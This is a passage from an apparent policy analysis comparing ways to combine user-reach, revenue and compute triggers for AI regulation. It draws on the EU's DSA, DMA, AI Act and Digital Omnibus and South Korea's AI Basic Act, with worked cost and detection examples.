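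Revenue is a much less reliable measure of reach when comparing different companies. A free chatbot with 100 million users might earn $4 a year from each through advertising, or $400 million, and stay below the threshold. A tool sold to 30,000 engineers at $20,000 each would bring in $600 million and pass it. The chatbot has more than 3,000 times as many users, but a regulator that used revenue to measure reach would rank the engineers' tool first.

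A firm's revenue includes sales that have nothing to do with AI, such as a retailer's shoes and furniture. Counting only revenue from AI would help, but companies increasingly build models into products they already sell, so someone would have to decide how much of a phone's price is for its assistant. Revenue can also understate the reach of a company that releases open-weight models, since it may earn nothing from the millions of people who use copies on other companies' servers.

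## Combining triggers

Every trigger misses some dangerous cases. A user count overlooks a hacking model that only a few organisations can use, and a compute threshold overlooks a small model that designs proteins. Legislators can combine triggers to close some of these gaps, and they have four ways of doing so:

- They can require both triggers. California's heavier duties, for example, apply only to developers that exceed a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.
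- They can treat either trigger as sufficient, as the EU's draft AI Act of November 2023 did with compute and business users.
- They can set a number and let an official depart from it. India's Rule 6 lets the ministry extend duties to services below the user threshold.
- They can keep the triggers separate and attach different duties to each, as the EU does by counting users in the DSA and looking at the model in the AI Act.

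A hybrid trigger joins the user reach and model capability triggers with "and", "or" or an official's judgement, and creates a single tier of regulated companies. Keeping the triggers separate creates two tiers, and a company can be in both.

### What each combination catches

Suppose a country has 1,000 AI companies, 100 of them risky. A capability test catches 70% of the risky companies and wrongly catches 10% of the safe ones. A user threshold catches 60% of the risky companies and wrongly catches 20% of the safe ones. Assume for now that the errors are independent, so a risky company that the test misses is as likely as any other risky company to exceed the user threshold.

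If either trigger is enough to designate a company, a risky company goes undesignated only when both triggers miss it. That happens in 30% × 40% = 12% of cases, so the rule catches 88% of risky companies. A safe company goes undesignated in 90% × 80% = 72% of cases, so the rule wrongly catches 28% of safe companies. If the law requires both triggers, it catches 70% × 60% = 42% of risky companies and 10% × 20% = 2% of safe ones.

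| Rule | Risky companies caught, out of 100 | Safe companies caught, out of 900 | Share of caught companies that are risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test alone | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| User count alone | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Either sufficient | 88 | 252 | 26% |
| Both required | 42 | 18 | 70% |

The better rule depends on what the duties cost. Moving from "both" to "either" adds 280 companies, 46 of them risky. If the duties cost each company €1 million, the change costs €280 million and is worthwhile only if covering a risky company prevents more than about €6.1 million of harm on average. For a duty that costs €10,000 per company, such as giving the regulator a local contact, that threshold falls to about €61,000.

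An official's judgement can reduce both kinds of error, but it takes a lot of staff time. Suppose officials review all 160 companies that the capability test catches and investigate 40 others after complaints. They release 45 of the safe companies and, by mistake, four of the risky ones. They also add 15 risky companies that the test missed, along with five safe ones. The tier now holds 81 risky companies and 50 safe ones, so it has far fewer false positives than the "either" rule and only slightly more false negatives. But if each of the 200 reviews takes one person two months, the work would occupy 33 people for a year, and the AI Office's whole evaluation unit has 36.

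### When reach and capability go together

Reach and capability aren't independent. Popular models are more likely to be capable, because people tend to prefer better models and because a company that can pay for a huge training run can usually pay for advertising too. But Anthropic gave Mythos to few users because it was so capable, and a company with millions of free users may give them a smaller model to save money.

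The size of the overlap matters because of a simple identity:

Caught by either = caught by the test + caught by the count − caught by both

Each additional company that meets both triggers therefore reduces the number of companies an "either" rule adds by one. The table holds each trigger's accuracy constant and changes only the overlap.

| How the triggers are related | Either: risky | Either: safe | Both: risky | Both: safe |
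|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 88 | 252 | 42 | 18 |
| Popular models are usually capable | 75 | 200 | 55 | 70 |
| Half the risky companies have dangerous models, half have dangerous audiences | 97 | 252 | 33 | 18 |

When popular models are usually capable, 55 of the risky companies and 70 of the safe ones meet both triggers. Adding a user count to the capability test is then not worthwhile, because it finds only five more risky companies and wrongly catches 110 more safe ones.

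The last row shows the results if companies are risky for different reasons. The capability test catches 48 of the 50 companies with dangerous models but only 22 of the 50 with dangerous audiences. The user count catches 12 of the first group and 48 of the second. Because each trigger catches most of the companies the other misses, designating companies that meet either one covers nearly every risky company, while requiring both misses two-thirds of them.

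Mythos and the companion chatbots fit this last pattern, since Mythos was highly capable but had few users, while the chatbots had many users and didn't need advanced models. Grok on X had both high capability and many users. A few well-known cases can't show which pattern is typical, and nobody has published the survey of models, users and harms that would settle it.

### The Digital Markets Act

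The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) combines numerical thresholds with judgement, so a company below the thresholds can be designated and one above them can be exempted. Because the Act aims to keep markets open to competition, its criteria concern economic power rather than danger. Article 3 defines a "gatekeeper" as a company with three qualities, each of which is presumed if the company meets the relevant thresholds.

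| Quality | What the Act accepts as a sign of it |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same service in at least three member states |
| A service that is an important gateway between businesses and consumers | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
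| An entrenched and durable position | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three financial years |

The presumption requires all three, although meeting either the turnover or the market-value threshold is enough for the financial part. A service with 60 million consumers and 8,000 business users would fall outside the presumption, however high its owner's turnover or market value.

A company that meets the thresholds can still argue that it exceptionally lacks the qualities they are meant to indicate. Google succeeded with Gmail in 2023, and Microsoft succeeded with its search engine, Bing, in 2024. In July 2024, the General Court rejected an argument by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, that its market value came mostly from its business in China. Bing remained a very large online search engine under the DSA. The two outcomes for Bing are consistent because a search engine can expose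 45 million people to illegal content without being a gateway that businesses depend on.

The Commission can also designate a company that falls short of the numerical thresholds. Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, had fewer than 45 million end users in the EU, but about eleven times the required number of business users. The Commission opened an investigation in September 2023 and found that consumers and app developers were locked in to iPadOS, and that end-user numbers were close to the threshold and likely to rise. On 29 April 2024 it designated iPadOS as an important gateway under Article 3(8).

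With a fixed threshold alone, the Commission could not have designated iPadOS until iPads had a few million more users. But the investigation took almost eight months, which is tolerable for an operating system because it changes slowly. In early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best public closed models, so an eight-month inquiry into one model's dangerous ability could end after anyone could download a model with a similar ability. The DMA's three-year test would work even worse for models, since most are obsolete within three years.

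### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea uses "and" for its most demanding duties and "or" for a cheap one. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Eichen, in *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, a model has to meet three conditions before its developer gets the safety duties for frontier AI:

- Training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
- The model represents the state of the art.
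- It could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

A developer that meets all three must run a risk management programme and update its written assessments every quarter. The assessors must be independent of the teams that build and sell the model. The developer must also report a safety incident to the science ministry within 24 hours, describe its first response within seven days, and explain within 15 days how it resolved the incident.

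Foreign companies without an address in South Korea may also need a local representative if they meet any one of several conditions. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), from a Korean law firm, lists total revenue of 1 trillion won in the previous year, AI revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of more than a million daily Korean users over the last three months of the year. International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, converts the two amounts to $662 million and $6.6 million. A company also needs a representative if the ministry has fined it for disobeying an order. These thresholds date from when the Act took effect. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that the government amended the decree on 20 July 2026 to reflect changes to the Act.

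The combination makes sense on cost. Appointing a representative is cheap, so it matters little if the rule covers some harmless companies. Quarterly assessments by an independent team are expensive, which is a reason to be more selective about which companies need them.

But three conditions joined by "and" can exclude too much. If each caught 80% of risky models independently, all three together would catch only 51%. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that when the Act took effect, the government believed no existing model anywhere met the conditions for the safety duties. Eleven months before the Act took effect, Epoch AI had estimated that Grok-3 was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Either the government doubted that estimate, or it thought Grok-3 failed one of the other conditions. Both explanations are awkward, because a developer can't easily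 predict how an official will judge "state of the art" or "widespread" effects.

Critics have attacked the law from both sides. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from a US think tank that favours light regulation, called the compute threshold blunt and preferred oversight based on how AI performs. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, from an association of privacy professionals, complained that very few models would ever meet the criteria in the draft decree. The complaint that the law is too weak seems stronger so far, because the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300) and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year except in extreme cases.

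### Where the EU's laws overlap

The EU has no single tier for AI companies, but one company can have duties under several laws at once. OpenAI will have the DSA's extra duties for ChatGPT from January 2027, and it already has the AI Act's duties for its most capable models. Google is in a similar position and is also a gatekeeper under the DMA.

A chatbot can come under the DSA through its own user numbers or as part of a designated platform. ChatGPT needed 45 million search users of its own. Grok was covered as part of X, which the Commission had already designated, so its own user count didn't matter. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source said the conclusion on ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is. A built-in chatbot with five million users can therefore have duties that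 an independent rival with 40 million users avoids.

The DMA can help a company that has extra duties under the DSA, because a company can be large enough to affect public debate and still need protection from a larger competitor. For example, Search Engine Journal reports that, under a Commission decision of July 2026, chatbots with search functions can qualify for access to Google's search data.

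The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, connects supervision under the DSA and the AI Act. Its new Article 75 makes the AI Office the only supervisor under the AI Act for two kinds of AI systems (finished products, as opposed to the models inside them). The first kind is systems that are, or are built into, a very large platform or search engine. The second is systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and critical infrastructure. The arrangement has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

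The DSA's user threshold now determines who enforces part of the AI Act. Suppose a marketplace with 44 million users builds a shopping assistant on another company's model. A national authority supervises the assistant. If the marketplace grows to 45 million users and the Commission designates it under the DSA, the AI Office takes over supervision, but the AI Act's requirements for the assistant stay the same.

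If the marketplace instead bought the finished assistant from a start-up, the AI Office would supervise the start-up as the provider. The national authority would normally still supervise the marketplace's own use of the assistant, because among companies that use a system, the AI Office supervises only those that also provide it or belong to the provider's group.

The AI Office supervises Grok inside X because X is a designated platform. It can also supervise Grok's separate app, however few users the app has, because xAI develops both the app and the model. Because the AI Office covers both kinds of system, one authority can enforce the new ban on nudification tools against Grok in X and in the app.

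The AI Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order it to explain how an AI system works. It can also make a company's promises legally binding. A company that refuses to cooperate risks a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. For a company with a turnover of €3.65 billion a year, the maximum is €500,000 a day.

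The DSA still applies alongside these powers. Under recital 32 of the Omnibus, the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit are the "first point of entry" for examining AI in a designated service. Officials enforcing the DSA may ask the AI Office for its opinion, and the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The authorities should take earlier fines into account so that a company doesn't pay twice for the same conduct.

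Under the same recital, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Suppose OpenAI tells the AI Office that a new model is unusually good at changing people's political opinions. The DSA team would want to know this before an election. If OpenAI refused to let the information be shared, the team would have to request it under the DSA, and might not know what to ask for.

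### The four forms applied to seven cases

The table applies the four forms to ChatGPT, ESM3 and the five cases from the comparison of harms. It uses the EU's thresholds, 45 million users and 10^25 FLOP, and assumes each rule was already in force. In the "Compute plus judgement" column, an official can add any service or model, including one that isn't general-purpose. Each hybrid form would impose all the duties from both EU laws, while the last column shows what the two laws do separately.

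| Case | Both required | Either sufficient | Compute plus judgement | Separate triggers and their duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, once it has 45 million users | Yes, before release | Yes, before release | AI Act before release: weapons, hacking, manipulation. DSA at 45 million users: minors, elections, illegal content |
| ESM3 | No | No | Possibly, once an official learns of it | Probably none, because it may not be general-purpose |
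| Companion chatbot with 20 million users | No | No | Possibly, after reports of harm | None for the companion company, unless it trains a large enough model itself |
| Grok on X | Yes, before the images appeared | Yes, before the images appeared | Yes, before the images appeared | DSA since 2023: illegal content, minors. AI Act: mainly other risks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No | Yes, before release | Yes, before release | AI Act before release: hacking tests, protection against theft |
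| Hugging Face intrusion | No, for an unreleased model | Yes, before the test | Yes, before the test | AI Act before the test, if its duties cover internal testing |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Not before release | Probably, before release | Probably, before release | AI Act before release: tests and risk reduction while no copies exist |

The entries for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models assume that training took more than 10^25 FLOP, though the companies haven't published the figures.

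Requiring both triggers works poorly because it covers only ChatGPT and Grok, and it covers ChatGPT late. It misses Mythos and OpenAI's unreleased model, which were dangerous regardless of audience size. It also needs a rule for matching models to services. Without one, a chatbot with 50 million users that switched to a smaller model at night to save money could move out of the tier every evening and back in every morning.

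An "either" rule and separate triggers cover the same five of the seven, so the choice between them affects only the duties. Counting each model's users, as Röttger and colleagues propose, might add the companion chatbot, because their threshold would probably be in the low millions.

Only an official's judgement could bring ESM3 under regulation, and it would probably come after people had downloaded the model. A general power to add anything dangerous also seems less useful in practice than it looks in a table, because an official has to notice the case, collect evidence and defend the decision in court. By early December 2026, officials had made no public decision using the AI Act's existing power to add a model below the compute threshold.

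### One tier or two regimes

The main dispute is whether to put all these companies into one hybrid tier or to keep two regimes, each with duties that fit the harms it addresses.

The main argument for a single tier is that some harms require both a capable model and a large audience. If a company puts a very persuasive model into a popular chatbot, someone has to assess the two together. Under two regimes, the DSA team may assume that the AI Office has examined the model, while the AI Office assumes that the DSA assessment covers the audience. A company can also easily leave its AI out of its risk reports altogether, as X did. Under a single tier, one assessment would cover both the model and the product, and the regulator could demand a change to either, whichever worked better.

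A single tier could also give companies more legal certainty. It took ten months to establish that ChatGPT was a search engine, and it is still unclear whether the DSA's extra duties cover conversations that don't search the web. A tier for any AI product with 45 million users would avoid both questions.

However, many of the duties would do nothing useful. Mythos Preview had no advertisements to archive and no feed to offer without profiling. Wikipedia, which would enter the tier through its user numbers, has no frontier model to protect from theft. In the invented country with 1,000 companies, an "either" rule with both sets of duties would impose 680 sets, two on each of 340 companies. Separate triggers would impose 400 sets, because only the 60 companies that met both triggers would have both sets.

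Lawmakers could limit the waste by giving each company in the tier only the duties that suit its risks, but they would then need a rule for choosing those duties. If user count triggered the duties on elections and minors, and compute triggered those on weapons and hacking, the single tier would in effect be two separate regimes.

Poorly matched duties are also easier to challenge in court. The General Court accepted the burden on Amazon because a very large marketplace can spread illegal content and infringe consumers' rights. That reasoning wouldn't obviously justify requiring the same marketplace to test for AI help with biological weapons, since running a marketplace doesn't make such help more likely. A company would have a better argument against that duty than Amazon had against an annual audit.

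A broad "either" rule would burden small firms most. By the lower estimate, the DSA's top tier costs a large platform $150 million. Even if a laboratory with $20 million in revenue could comply for a twentieth of that, $7.5 million, it would spend more than a third of its revenue, partly on duties designed for social networks.

Requiring both triggers would spare the laboratory, but it would also exempt a dangerous model that few people use. Adjusting the duties to the company's size is a better answer. The Omnibus, for example, lets providers of high-risk AI systems scale their quality management to the size of their organisation as long as the level of protection stays the same. It also extends some of the relief for small businesses to slightly larger ones. According to the text that the Council of the European Union circulated in June 2026, these companies would otherwise face the rules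 for large enterprises as soon as they outgrew the small-business category.

For regulators, the choice between two regimes and a single tier is closer. Two regimes need two groups of specialists, and a company may receive two requests for the same document. But a single tier would still need specialists in both teenagers' mental health and hacking, and it could overwhelm a small office with irrelevant reports. In the invented country, officials would receive 280 assessments of risks for which the company had met no trigger. The Omnibus requires the AI Office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget negotiations.

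Two regimes therefore seem better for most companies, while the argument for a single tier is strongest for the few that meet both triggers. The EU could require a joint assessment of the model and the service for those few, without putting everyone else into the same tier. It would also have to let officials share what they learn without the company's permission.

Joint assessment would be harder when the platform and the model belong to different companies. A social network that rents a model can study how its users respond, but it may not know how the developer trained the model or what the model can do without its safeguards. The developer knows more about the model but can't observe the network's users. Both companies could complete honest assessments and still miss the danger unless the law required them to share the relevant results with each other.
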